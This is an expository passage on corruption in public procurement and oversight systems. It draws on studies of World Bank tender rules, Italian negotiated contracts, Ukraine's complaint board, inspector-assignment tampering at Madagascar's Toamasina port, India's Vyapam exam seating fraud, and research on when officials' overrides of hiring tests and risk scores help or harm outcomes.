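The World Bank lends money to governments and sets procurement rules for the projects it finances. In November 2003 it required borrowers to advertise tenders electronically and extended the use of electronic procurement. Borrowers also had to publish procurement plans and submit to a review before rejecting all the bids in a tender.

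Projects from before 1 November 2003 kept the old rules. Because projects run for years, the same countries awarded contracts under both sets of rules at the same time. David-Barrett and Fazekas used this overlap to compare contracts from more than 100 developing countries. They matched each contract under the new rules with one under the old rules that was similar in value, sector and year. The countries and buyers in each pair also had similar records of corruption risk.

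The main measure is the share of tenders with a single bidder. A single bid is a warning sign of corruption but does not prove it, because there can be an innocent cause, such as a product that only one firm makes.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single bids, all procedures | 22.4% | 18.7% |
| Single bids in competitive procedures | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Contracts awarded through less competitive procedures | 7.3% | 9.6% |
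| Single bids in less competitive procedures | 67.3% | 81.0% |
| Contracts signed within 14 days of the award | 25.0% | 29.4% |

(The study's abstract gives 61% instead of 67.3%, but the detailed results support the higher figure.)

In competitive tenders, which the reform targeted, single bidding fell by almost half. The new rules barely touched less competitive procedures, such as direct contracts with one firm and requests for quotes from a few, and buyers used these more often and with fewer bidders. This suggests that buyers who could no longer easily favour a firm in an open tender did so through these procedures instead. If the reform had made officials more honest in general, single bidding should have stayed the same or fallen there too.

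Honest buyers might also have chosen direct contracts to avoid the new paperwork. Because a direct contract involves only one firm, this would raise the share of single bids without any corruption. The rise from 67.3% to 81.0% is estimated from only 168 contracts under each set of rules, and the true increase could be anywhere between 4 and 23 points. The evidence that buyers used these procedures more is stronger, because it comes from 7,515 contracts under each set of rules.

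By a rough estimate, displacement undid about a third of the reform's effect on single bidding. Weighting the two kinds of procedure by their shares gives an overall single-bidding rate of about 22% under the old rules and 17% under the new ones. If the less competitive procedures had stayed as they were, the rate under the new rules would have been about 14%. David-Barrett and Fazekas are more pessimistic and think the net benefit may have been nil. They point to the rise in hurried signatures, which can leave a contract vague enough for a firm to underdeliver, and to a fall in the share of contracts won by foreign firms, which usually have fewer local connections.

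All the contracts in the study were large or risky enough for Bank staff to review them at key stages before the award, so displacement happened under their oversight. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may find a good reason for each direct contract and not notice that the number of direct contracts is growing.

Ukraine runs its tenders on a platform called Prozorro, but buyers can award some contracts directly. In *Billions outside Prozorro* (2026), the anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine analysed 14 months of large direct awards and found that five legal grounds accounted for 84.4% of their value, so a reviewer could cover most of the money by checking awards made on those grounds. But according to *Billions without any real competition*, an article in The Public, state auditors criticised the economy ministry's report on procurement in 2025 because it mainly covered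 purchases through Prozorro. Such a report would show an improvement if buyers simply moved their most suspicious contracts off the platform.

### Negotiated contracts in Italy

Despite the World Bank's experience, evidence from Italy suggests that banning every procedure that lets officials choose whom to deal with would go too far. Italian officials have two main kinds of discretion over public works. They can negotiate with invited firms instead of opening the tender to everyone, and they can score bids on quality as well as price.

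Decarolis and colleagues linked more than 200,000 works contracts from 2000 to 2016 to confidential police records. They classed a firm as investigated if police had investigated any of its owners or top managers for corruption. These firms won 17% of the contracts. Some of the people investigated were surely innocent, but convictions would be a worse measure, because the legal time limit on Italian corruption cases often expires before the courts can finish them.

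Negotiated contracts as a whole were no more likely than open ones to go to an investigated firm. Investigated firms won more often only when the official invited fewer firms than the law normally requires, and the increase was 1.9 percentage points, or about 11%. Quality scoring, which can also deter bidders, raised an investigated firm's chance of winning by one percentage point. Officials under investigation chose one of these two forms 2.9 percentage points more often than other officials.

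However, administrations with at least one investigated official used the risky forms 1.9 points less often than others. Decarolis and colleagues suggest that higher authorities restrict discretion where they expect officials to abuse it, while corrupt individuals use whatever discretion they can still get.

Italy later raised the value limit for negotiated contracts in steps, reaching €1 million in 2011, and their share of contracts grew from 10% in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Officials invited the required number of firms in 83% of negotiated contracts. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the expansion increased the number of contracts won by investigated firms by only 0.05%, while delays fell by 14%.

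The police records may understate corruption in the negotiated contracts that look clean. Police usually open an investigation after a losing bidder complains, and the study acknowledges that this is less likely in a negotiated procedure, where there are fewer losers and a corrupt official can avoid inviting firms that might complain. An official could also meet the legal minimum number of invited firms by inviting the intended winner and several of its friends. The records still show a difference between negotiated contracts that met the minimum and those that didn't, which would be hard to explain if all negotiation were equally corrupt.

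The form of discretion matters as well as the amount. An Indian road tender is open to any qualified firm but attracts about two bids on average, so an official who rejects one has usually chosen the winner. An Italian official who negotiates formally has more discretion but invites about seven firms, and then has to justify the choice to those that lose. A government can let officials choose whom to invite and still require a minimum number of firms, publish the list and examine every case below the minimum. Some lists will be short for good reasons, such as an emergency or a lack of qualified firms, but there should be few enough short lists to check.

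### Complaint boards as a review layer

Disappointed bidders make good watchdogs because they know the market and want the contract. In many countries they can complain to a review body, which can order the buyer to change its decision. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) has written a handbook for members of such bodies who know procurement well but have no judicial training. These members' expertise helps them recognise an absurd specification, but they may have worked with the buyers whose decisions they now judge.

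Ukrainian bidders complain to a board at the Antimonopoly Committee, the country's competition authority. The Business Ombudsman Council's *AMCU satisfies company's complaint* describes a case in which a buyer of LED lighting rejected a bid because it lacked a lighting design made in a particular computer program. The winning bidder had submitted a design, but it broke state building rules. The ombudsman urged the board to give the case a full and impartial hearing, and the board upheld the complaint. Without a review body, nobody would have had the power to act on the rejected firm's strong argument.

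The board can also correct a specification before a firm loses a tender because of it. In October 2018 it ruled against a buyer whose technical requirements for welding electrodes were so specific that an average manufacturer could not meet them all, according to Mondaq's *Discrimination In Tender Documentation*.

Transparency International Ukraine analysed all the complaints to the board from 2016 to 2019. The board granted 20% of them in 2016 and almost half in 2019. Complaints also became more common, reaching about 1,000 a month in the second half of 2019. Even so, bidders disputed only 4% of ordinary open tenders that year, compared with 16% of those that buyers also published in English. Bidders seem to complain mostly about the most valuable contracts, so a corrupt buyer of cheaper goods has less to fear from the board.

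When the board upheld a complaint about the terms of a tender, buyers changed the terms in only about half the cases. A later version of the procurement law introduced fines for ignoring the board and stopped buyers from cancelling a tender during a dispute. Ukraine's wartime rules keep the right to appeal and give firms 24 hours to correct errors in their bids, according to an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent. The chance to correct errors helps limit corruption because it leaves officials with fewer trivial grounds for rejecting a bid.

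Bidders have no complaint board to appeal to over purchases made through Prozorro Market, the platform's catalogue for standard goods. Transparency International Ukraine's *Discrimination in coal procurement on Prozorro Market* reports many complaints from coal suppliers about buyers who set excessive quality requirements or asked for documents that the law does not require. Buyers could write extra conditions into the draft contract even though coal has clear national quality standards and so seems easy to buy automatically. The suppliers had to take their complaints to a campaign group.

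A complaint board is worth bribing. A buyer may pay it to dismiss a justified complaint, and a losing firm may pay it to overturn an honest award. Threats work too, whether against the board or against the bidder, as in the alleged kidnapping of the Albanian entrepreneur. The Ukrainian figures contain no evidence that the board was captured, but they would be unlikely to show it. A rise in successful complaints could mean that firms were arguing their cases better, as Transparency International Ukraine believes, or that some had found a board member willing to favor them.

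Detecting capture requires comparing many rulings on similar facts. This was impractical in Ukraine for years because nobody could search the board's decisions well enough to tell when it sided with buyers and when with sellers, according to the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open procurement data. A team of open-data advocates then built a tool that combines the decisions with tender records from Prozorro. A firm can use it to find precedents for its complaint, and a journalist can look for a buyer that wins the kinds of cases other buyers lose.

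## People who run the system and decide who checks what

Officials who use a tender platform cannot open a bid early or lose it, but the platform's system administrator may be able to do both. An administrator does not need to sign an override or give a reason. The person who assigns inspectors to cases has a similar power, because a firm that can pick its own inspector doesn't need anyone to change the result afterwards.

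This kind of capture is hard to study because the files look normal. The best evidence comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main seaport, where the customs service gave researchers almost four years of its records. In *Corruption in Customs* (2021), Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues used those records to show that somebody was tampering with the software that assigned inspectors.

### The lottery in Toamasina

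Importers in Madagascar usually hire a customs broker, a licensed firm that files the import declaration for them. The declaration lists the goods and their value, and customs uses it to calculate the tax. The most common fraud is declaring too low a value. An inspector reads the papers, sometimes has the container opened, and can raise the declared value or report fraud.

Inspectors have a lot of discretion, so the rules stop brokers from choosing among them. The software is supposed to give each new declaration to the inspector on duty who has the fewest waiting. Fast inspectors therefore receive more declarations than slow ones, but assignment should otherwise be effectively random and not depend on which broker filed the declaration. The port manager can move a declaration to another inspector, for example when someone is ill.

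There was a lot to gain from getting around the lottery. About 16 inspectors worked at the port. Each collected an average of $4.8 million in tax every six months and earned a salary of about $11,000 a year. That is a very good salary in Madagascar, and inspectors also received 5% to 20% of the fines they issued. But in the researchers' 2017 survey of inspectors across the country, only 6% believed that unethical conduct was punished, and almost a third reported regular threats from businesses. Many brokers in Toamasina were former customs officials and socialized with the inspectors.

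### Counting who meets whom

No one can tell from a single declaration whether the lottery was fair, because a fair lottery could have assigned it to any inspector. The researchers therefore counted how often each inspector handled each broker's declarations over half a year. In a fair lottery, an inspector who handles 6% of the port's declarations should handle about 6% of each broker's.

Suppose a broker files 173 declarations in half a year, which was the average in Toamasina. The other numbers in this example are invented.

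| Inspector | Share of all declarations in the port | Expected from this broker | Observed | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10 | 12 | 1 point |
| B | 10% | 17 | 20 | 2 points |
| C | 6% | 10 | 40 | 17 points |

Inspectors A and B received slightly more of this broker's declarations than expected, as happens by chance, but Inspector C received far more. A fair lottery would give C 20 or more less than once in a hundred half-years, and 40 practically never.

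The port had about 690 inspector–broker pairs, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag around seven by chance. Chalendard and colleagues used a stricter test. They did not know exactly how fast each inspector worked, so they simulated the lottery under 1,000 assumptions about speed and flagged a pair only if the two met more often than chance could plausibly explain under at least 99% of them.

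The test flagged 23 pairs in an average half-year. Between January 2015 and November 2017, flagged pairs accounted for 10.3% of the 45,058 declarations in the sample. The researchers also ran the test on two kinds of declaration for which nobody had much reason to pay for a particular inspector. It flagged none of the tax-exempt declarations and 1% of those from trusted firms whose goods customs did not inspect. An innocent cause, such as overlapping work schedules, should have produced flagged pairs in these declarations too.

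The 10.3% figure is only a rough measure of the tampering. It includes every declaration a flagged pair handled, so in the example it would count all 40 of inspector C's, although about ten would have reached C anyway. It also misses any bribes brokers paid to inspectors whom the lottery had chosen fairly. If every inspector had been willing to take bribes, brokers would have had no reason to pay to get a particular one, and the test would have found nothing.

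### The override that explained little

The system's official override was the port manager's power to reassign declarations, and the records show each use of it. The manager reassigned 6% of declarations. These changes made the lottery less fair because the manager was more likely to move a declaration that had first gone to an inspector outside the broker's flagged pairs.

But flagged pairs already had 9.9% of declarations before the manager reassigned any, and 10.3% afterwards, so most of the tampering happened inside the software. An auditor who stopped every bad reassignment would have left the scheme almost intact.

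An external auditor of the IT system in Madagascar noticed that staff were using its administrator account, which can override basic settings, several times a day. Such an account is normally needed a few times a year. The auditor was also suspicious of how many people were queuing to see the head of the IT department, whose job did not normally involve meeting clients.

The system did not record which inspectors were logged on at a given time or exactly when it assigned each declaration. Without those records, nobody could check an individual assignment against the rule, so the customs service had to rely on statistics.

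### What a chosen inspector was worth

Frequent pairing does not prove corruption, so the researchers looked at what the pairs did. The declarations that reached them were riskier than average, with higher tax rates and lower declared prices for similar goods. Half were for shipments that should have yielded more than $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of other declarations.

Inspectors cleared such shipments faster, though one would expect them to inspect them more closely. When an inspector's excess share of a broker's declarations was 10 percentage points higher, clearance took about four hours less and the chance that the inspector reported fraud was 2.8 percentage points lower. Inspectors reported fraud in only 8% of all declarations, so for inspector C in the example the chance would fall from 8% to roughly 3%.

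The researchers never saw a bribe change hands, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all of their results. The results barely changed when they took account of how many declarations an inspector and broker had handled together before, which suggests that inspectors were not faster simply because they knew the broker well. Familiarity also would not explain why the riskiest shipments went to these pairs. These inspectors were more lenient with their paired brokers than with others. If brokers had paid the IT staff only for honest inspectors who were bad at the job, those inspectors would have been equally lenient with everyone.

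The average declaration handled by a flagged pair brought in $11,423 in tax. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the excess pairing it would have brought in $2,962 (26%) more, and that the port as a whole would have collected about 3% more, or $2.3 million per half-year. These estimates depend on the goods' true value, which the researchers inferred from the prices that exporting countries reported. They also cover only this scheme, not all customs fraud in the port.

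In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the state's losses and five brokers for more than 70%. The inspector with the largest losses cost the state about $677,000 but still collected $6.5 million, above the average of $4.8 million. The scheme steered the most valuable shipments to corrupt inspectors, so they collected a lot even after undercharging. A manager who ranked inspectors by the revenue they brought in would have rewarded some of the worst offenders.

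### An outside body runs the lottery

After seeing the first results, the head of customs punished some inspectors or pressed them to retire, and suspended the head of the IT department. On 18 November 2017 the customs service put GasyNet, a public-private partnership that already helped it with risk analysis, in charge of the lottery. GasyNet used its own software to assign inspectors, and the suspicious pairs almost disappeared. Tax revenue rose in the first few months.

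About four months later, the pairs came back. GasyNet's lottery was still fair, but it could only assign the declarations GasyNet received. The customs system automatically notified GasyNet whenever a broker registered a declaration. Staff in the customs IT department had found a way to switch off these notifications temporarily, and GasyNet never received the declarations that brokers registered while they were off.

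By November 2018 the IT staff had withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%. Some belonged to brokers who had probably paid nothing and happened to file while the notifications were off. But flagged pairs handled 36% of the withheld declarations, and these were often the same pairs as before the reform.

GasyNet found the tampering only when it compared its own list of declarations with the customs service's list of all those that had cleared. Every declaration on the customs list should also have been on GasyNet's, but 1,275 were missing. GasyNet could not have found the problem by checking its own work, because there was hardly any excess pairing among the 16,461 declarations for which it had drawn inspectors.

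The withheld declarations had tax rates 8.8 points higher than the others and declared prices about 20% lower relative to similar goods. Declarations can go missing for innocent reasons, such as a network failure, but a failure would affect cheap and valuable shipments alike. It would also not explain why so many of the withheld declarations ended up with the broker's old partner.

The scheme now involved fewer declarations but took a larger share of the tax due on them. The roughly 460 declarations that were withheld and handled by a flagged pair would have brought in 130% more tax without the corruption, compared with 26% more for flagged declarations before the reform. Chalendard and colleagues put the total loss in the year after the reform at 2.6% of revenue, not much below the earlier 3%. They describe these figures as crude, but if they are roughly right, a safeguard that covered 93%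 of cases prevented only a small part of the loss, because the corrupt staff could choose which cases to leave out.

The customs service could have kept the lottery and watched the inspectors more closely. It tried something like this from October 2018. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, in which the service told inspectors that a random selection of risky declarations would be checked afterwards. Inspectors scanned more of these shipments but did not find more fraud or collect more tax. The experiment followed a period of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected new bosses who would not follow up. Even so, a threat of monitoring is weak where few people believe anyone gets punished.

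The customs service eventually ended the withholding with better IT infrastructure, and kept the outside lottery.

### Seats in an exam hall

The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh had a similar problem with exam seats. Its examination board, known by the Hindi abbreviation Vyapam, ran entrance tests for medical colleges and recruitment tests for state jobs. The board's own staff designed and ran the computer process that gave each candidate a roll number and an exam centre. These seemingly clerical details determined who sat next to whom.

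In *Nidhi Kaim Versus State of Madhya Pradesh & Others Etc*, a 2016 judgment of India's Supreme Court, Justice Chelameswar describes what the board found when it examined the medical tests of 2008 to 2012. Each year the computer allotted roll numbers in a pattern, but it had given some pairs of candidates consecutive numbers that the pattern would not have produced. The stronger candidate, whom the courts called the "scorer", sat in front of the weaker one, the "beneficiary", who could copy. Most pairs gave largely the same answers, including the wrong ones. Most scorers came from outside the state, and most did not take up a place at any of its medical colleges despite their high marks.

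Nobody had to alter a score for this to work. An auditor who compared the answer sheets with the published marks would have found no discrepancy, because the beneficiary had given those answers.

The tampering was easier to prove than in Toamasina because the seating followed a fixed pattern instead of a lottery. If roll numbers run in alphabetical order, a Sharma between two Agrawals stands out, but only if someone looks. The board investigated these five years only after the police made arrests over the 2013 test and asked for information about earlier ones. It then cancelled the admissions of 634 students, 319 of them from 2012. More than 38,000 people had sat the test that year, so the suspicious pairs would have been easy to miss in the overall results.

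Such evidence shows more clearly that somebody tampered with the seating than that a particular student paid for it. The students complained that the board had given them no hearing or reasons, and that many cases did not fit the pattern of scorers and beneficiaries. The state's High Court still upheld the cancellations, and the Supreme Court let them stand in 2017.

The criminal cases have mostly been against people outside the board. In November 2019 a special court convicted 31 people over a 2013 test for police constables. The Quint's *Key Conspirator in Vyapam Case Sentenced to 10 Years in Jail* lists them as 12 candidates, 12 people who sat the test in their place and seven middlemen. Another court jailed 12 people in December 2025 for impersonation in the 2011 medical test, according to IANS's *'Betrayal of deserving candidates...': Indore court jails 12 Vyapam scam case convicts*.

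Trials were still going on in August 2026, when a court sentenced an impersonator and the candidate who had arranged the impersonation to three years each. IANS's *Vyapam scam* (2026) reports that an invigilator had caught the impersonator because he did not look like the photograph on record. There seems to be no reported verdict on the board's own computer staff. This may be partly because an invigilator can catch an impersonator in the exam room, but proving who changed a roll number requires reliable records of who used the system.

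### Tenders on the state's portal

In another case, somebody allegedly altered tenders on the same state's procurement portal so that chosen firms became the lowest bidders. The allegation, described in the Madhya Pradesh High Court's *Nandkishore Bramhne Vs. State of M.P. through EOW* (2019), remains unproven. The police opened the case after a report by India's Computer Emergency Response Team, a government cybersecurity body. The case covered nine tenders for water, roads and other public works, together worth about Rs30 billion (more than $400 million).

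The trial court heard 35 witnesses and in 2022 acquitted all six accused because the prosecution had not proved the charges, according to The Pioneer's *6 accused in e tender scam acquitted*. A related money-laundering case also failed because the High Court of another state, Telangana, found no concrete evidence to justify it, and the Supreme Court later refused to interfere, Indian Masterminds reports.

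Investigators then asked to close an e-tendering case, but a court in Bhopal refused in December 2024. Free Press Journal's *Bhopal* (2024) reports that the judge told them to ask an internet provider about the traffic from one address. The state's chief minister told the assembly in March 2025 that the investigation had restarted, but in July Sharma's *Biggest Financial Scam Of MP! Even After Six Months Of Court Order* (2025) reported that it had not begun. By then the tenders were about seven years old, and the provider may no longer have had the records.

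Counting pairs would not have helped much here, because nine tenders are too few to show a pattern. An investigator needs to know what each firm originally bid. If an outside body receives a sealed copy of every bid when the firm submits it, anyone can later compare that copy with the bid that officials opened. A mismatch would prove that the bid had changed, but not who changed it. A match would protect the staff who run the portal, who otherwise have no good way to show that they left the bids alone.

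### Judges and other overseers chosen by lot

Institutions other than customs agencies also rely on random assignment. Chalendard and colleagues cite a World Bank count of 162 countries that assign court cases to judges at random. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned environmental auditors to factories at random. Chalendard and colleagues believe others could adapt their test to settings like these.

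In a court, the test would compare how often each judge hears each law firm's cases with how often chance would bring them together. It would have to allow for judges who specialise and for related cases that are deliberately sent to the same judge. The harm would also be harder to measure than in customs, where researchers can compare a declared price with the usual price for the same goods, because judgments have no similar benchmark.

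Courts can also be captured without a corrupt judge. Judges honestly differ in how they read the law and how severely they sentence, and lawyers know their reputations. A party that bribes a clerk to send its case to a sympathetic judge gains an advantage even if the judge never learns of the bribe. Rules against bribing judges would not prevent this, and an investigator would find no trace of it in the judge's bank account. The same could happen wherever overseers differ in strictness and someone else assigns their cases.

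### Did every case enter the lottery?

The withheld declarations in Toamasina suggest that any system that assigns overseers by lot should let someone outside the agency confirm that every case entered the lottery. Having an outsider run the draw or inspect its software is not enough, since GasyNet's draw was fair and corrupt staff kept declarations out of it.

The outsider needs a complete list of cases to compare with the draw, preferably one that the agency's IT staff cannot edit. In Toamasina the second list came from the customs service. The comparison worked because staff had hidden declarations from GasyNet without also removing them from the customs records, which more careful staff might have tried to do. A separate company runs the port's container terminal and weighs containers when they arrive, so its records could provide another check. In a court or a procurement office, the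 people who file cases and bids could get a numbered receipt, with a copy to the outside body, which would notice if a number was missing from the draw.

Checks by an outside body matter most where one agency builds the system, runs it and keeps its records. The agency behind Albania's AI minister might be in that position if the government lets the system evaluate tenders. The outside body should also see every reassignment made after cases are assigned by lottery, because even a complete and fair lottery is of little use if a manager can quietly move the valuable cases later.

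Somebody also has to compare the lists regularly. The withholding in Toamasina seems to have come to light only in late November 2018, about eight months after the suspicious pairs had returned, although comparing the two lists would have exposed it on any day in between. An agency that uses a lottery should make one person responsible for comparing the lists every day, and that person should not report to the head of IT.

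## Telling a useful override from a favour

An auditor cannot tell from a single changed exam result whether the official corrected a mistake or sold a favour. Several hundred overrides provide better evidence, if the auditor also knows how each case turned out. Economists have compared outcomes in this way for managers who overrule a job test and judges who overrule a risk score. They were studying judgement, not corruption, but an auditor who suspects favours has to start with the same comparison.

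### Three reasons to overrule a system

Officials may overrule a system because they have information it lacks, for example that a bidder's factory burned down last week. They may also think they have such information and be wrong. Or they may want a particular person to win because of kinship, money or a threat.

| Reason for the override | How the cases should turn out | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|
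| Knowledge the system lacks | Better than if the system had decided | Anyone whom the facts support |
| Honest error | No better, and often worse | Nobody in particular, though a prejudice can help a whole group |
| Favouritism | Usually worse | People who can reward or threaten the official |

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, express the choice as a formula. A manager's satisfaction with hiring a worker is

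U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else that draws the manager to the applicant, and k is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the manager gives to b. A manager with a k of zero overrules the test only when private information points the other way, so managers of this kind who overrule it more often should make better hires. A manager with a high k also overrules the test often, but hires worse people.

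In this model, b can represent a liking for people with the same hobbies or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. A bribe would enter the formula in the same place. An auditor can therefore use outcomes to tell overrides based on knowledge from those based on error or favour, but has to look at who benefited to tell an honest error from a favour.

Good outcomes don't prove that an official acted honestly either. If five candidates are about equally able, an official can sell the job to one of them and the work will be done just as well.

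### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their results, an approach researchers call an outcome test. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably held Black applicants to a higher standard. Applied to overrides, the test compares the outcomes of people whom officials chose against the system's advice with those of similar people whom the system chose.

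Suppose a city has 200 vacancies for clerks and a computer picks the 200 best candidates. Officials reject 50 of them and appoint 50 lower-ranked candidates instead. A year later, 120 of the computer's 150 remaining choices (80%) are doing satisfactory work, but only 30 of the officials' 50 (60%) are. The overrides look like mistakes or favours.

But the officials put their 50 choices in place of the 50 candidates they rejected, not the 150 clerks who kept their jobs, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have worked out.

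| Rejected candidates who would have done well | Good clerks if the computer had decided alone | Good clerks with the overrides | Effect of the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 140 | 150 | 10 more |
| 30 of 50 | 150 | 150 | None |
| 40 of 50 | 160 | 150 | 10 fewer |

The simple test assumes the last row, in which the rejected candidates were as good as the accepted ones. This means assuming the officials learned nothing from the files they read. If they spotted forged diplomas, the first row may be closer to the truth. Without any such assumption, the effect could be anything from 30 more good clerks to 20 fewer.

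Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. It is worst for overrides that shut someone out. A firm that loses a contract never builds the road, so its work cannot provide evidence against an official who took money to disqualify it.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. Half of all workers left within about 99 days, after weeks of paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed.

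The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could make a comparison like the one for electronic tendering in India. Testing lengthened the average stay by just over 25%, or by about 14% when the researchers counted only jobs that had already ended. The test evidently gave managers useful information.

The researchers then asked whether managers who overruled the ratings more often hired better people. A raw count of overrides would have been unfair, since a manager with few green (higher-rated) applicants has to hire some yellow ones. For each applicant hired, they counted one violation for every higher-rated applicant left without a job, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool of applicants. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring the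 yellow counts as seven violations because seven greens are left without a job. Hiring four yellows over all ten greens would have made 40 violations, so the manager's exception rate is 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Pools can also differ in ways the colours do not capture. The researchers compared managers at the same location whose pools had a similar size and mix of colours. They averaged each manager's rate over all the pools he or she had handled, typically 18, so one unusually weak batch of green applicants would barely affect the result.

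Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires. Workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for how often they overruled it than at a firm whose managers were at the 90th.

The firms did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look in the data like someone who ignored the test. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers should run out of green applicants less often.

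The researchers also found a partial way around the selective labels problem. Managers sometimes passed over a high-rated applicant and hired the same person in a later month, so the researchers could see how long some rejected applicants stayed. Greens whom managers had passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance.

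The researchers found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, though they had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires.

A government could not simply copy this measure, because civil servants rarely leave. A mayor's nephew appointed through an override may stay for thirty years. An agency would need to measure the quality of the work, and someone other than the official who made the appointment would have to assess it.

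### Judges who departed from a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many judges receive a computer-generated score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

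Judges also differ in how many people they think should go free, and a strict judge will see less misconduct simply by jailing more people. To remove this difference, the researchers compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 83% with the lowest scores. The effect of a judge's discretion is then

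effect = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the score at the same release rate

and a positive number means that the judge did worse than the score.

The selective labels problem also applies here, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The court's rota solved much of it. Which judge heard a case depended on the shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place went to different judges more or less by chance, and the judges saw similar people. When a judge released nearly everyone with a low score, the researchers could therefore see how the whole low-score group behaved, including people whom stricter judges would have jailed. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

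Without this step, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the score, because the jailed defendants might all have behaved well or all badly if released.

With it, they estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the score. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the usual rate. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. But 10% of the judges beat the score, so abolishing overrides would also have prevented some good decisions.

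The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and in similar cases. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the score left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

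An anti-corruption agency would face two difficulties in using this method. The method depends on random assignment, so tampering like that in Toamasina would spoil the measurement as well as the inspections. It is also more reliable for groups than for individuals. Even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each, most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to show who was good and who was bad.

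A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gave a judge the risk recommendation in randomly selected cases. When the judge did not see it, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation about 30% of the time. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse, mainly because it called for cash bail too often. This result may partly reflect a difference in strictness, which the comparison at equal release rates removes. The county also used a different score, and a result from one courtroom may not apply to others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that judges override often, but that evidence on when overriding helps is still limited.

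### Overrides outside the courtroom

The best recent evidence that discretion can be useful comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For some families, the teams could consult a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or simply pick those with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the teams that used it, though the trial could not test this directly.

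Their outcome measure, which comes from hospital records, avoids two weaknesses of the clerks example. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not a social worker has visited, so outcomes exist for the cases the teams turned down, and the social workers did not write the records.

Sometimes the override itself changes the outcome. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers in Georgia who could supervise a parolee more or less closely than an algorithm advised. Closer supervision than advised led to less reoffending, and lighter supervision made no significant difference. The officers may have recognised people who were riskier than their scores indicated, but closer supervision might have helped anyone. Similarly, an official who favours a friend's firm for a contract and later inspects its work can make the override look wise.

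Officials may also override better when they can see why the system reached its result. In a lending experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), evaluators who saw the algorithm's main reasons disagreed with it about as often as before, but more often in the right cases.

### Signs that point to favours

These studies show that many people overrule a system because of poor judgement or bias, and that some do it well. None of them traced a payment or showed bribery. An auditor who finds that an official's overrides turn out badly has reason to look further, starting with who gained from them.

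Overrides can form a suspicious pattern without any crime, as one retailer's stocking decisions show. A model recommended which products its stores should carry, and managers could override it. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, 7% of the overrides for the company's own stores left out a product the model had recommended. For independently owned stores the figure was 37%, in line with what the owners wanted, and these decisions turned out worse. The managers were probably pleasing people they had to work with. The same figures would justify an investigation if the beneficiaries were a mayor's campaign donors.

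Comparing groups of beneficiaries can also mislead. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The bank treats two groups alike, but one has more applicants far above that cutoff, so its borrowers repay 71% of the time and the other group's 64%. In the same way, an official's acquaintances could do worse than strangers after an override even if the official held both to the same standard.

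Gaebler and Goel show that it also helps to compare how often each group gets a favourable decision. If acquaintances get overrides more often than strangers and also do worse afterwards, the official has probably set a lower bar for them. The proof assumes, roughly, that the official can judge both groups equally well. This is doubtful when the official has known one candidate since childhood, so the result is a good reason to investigate but not to convict.

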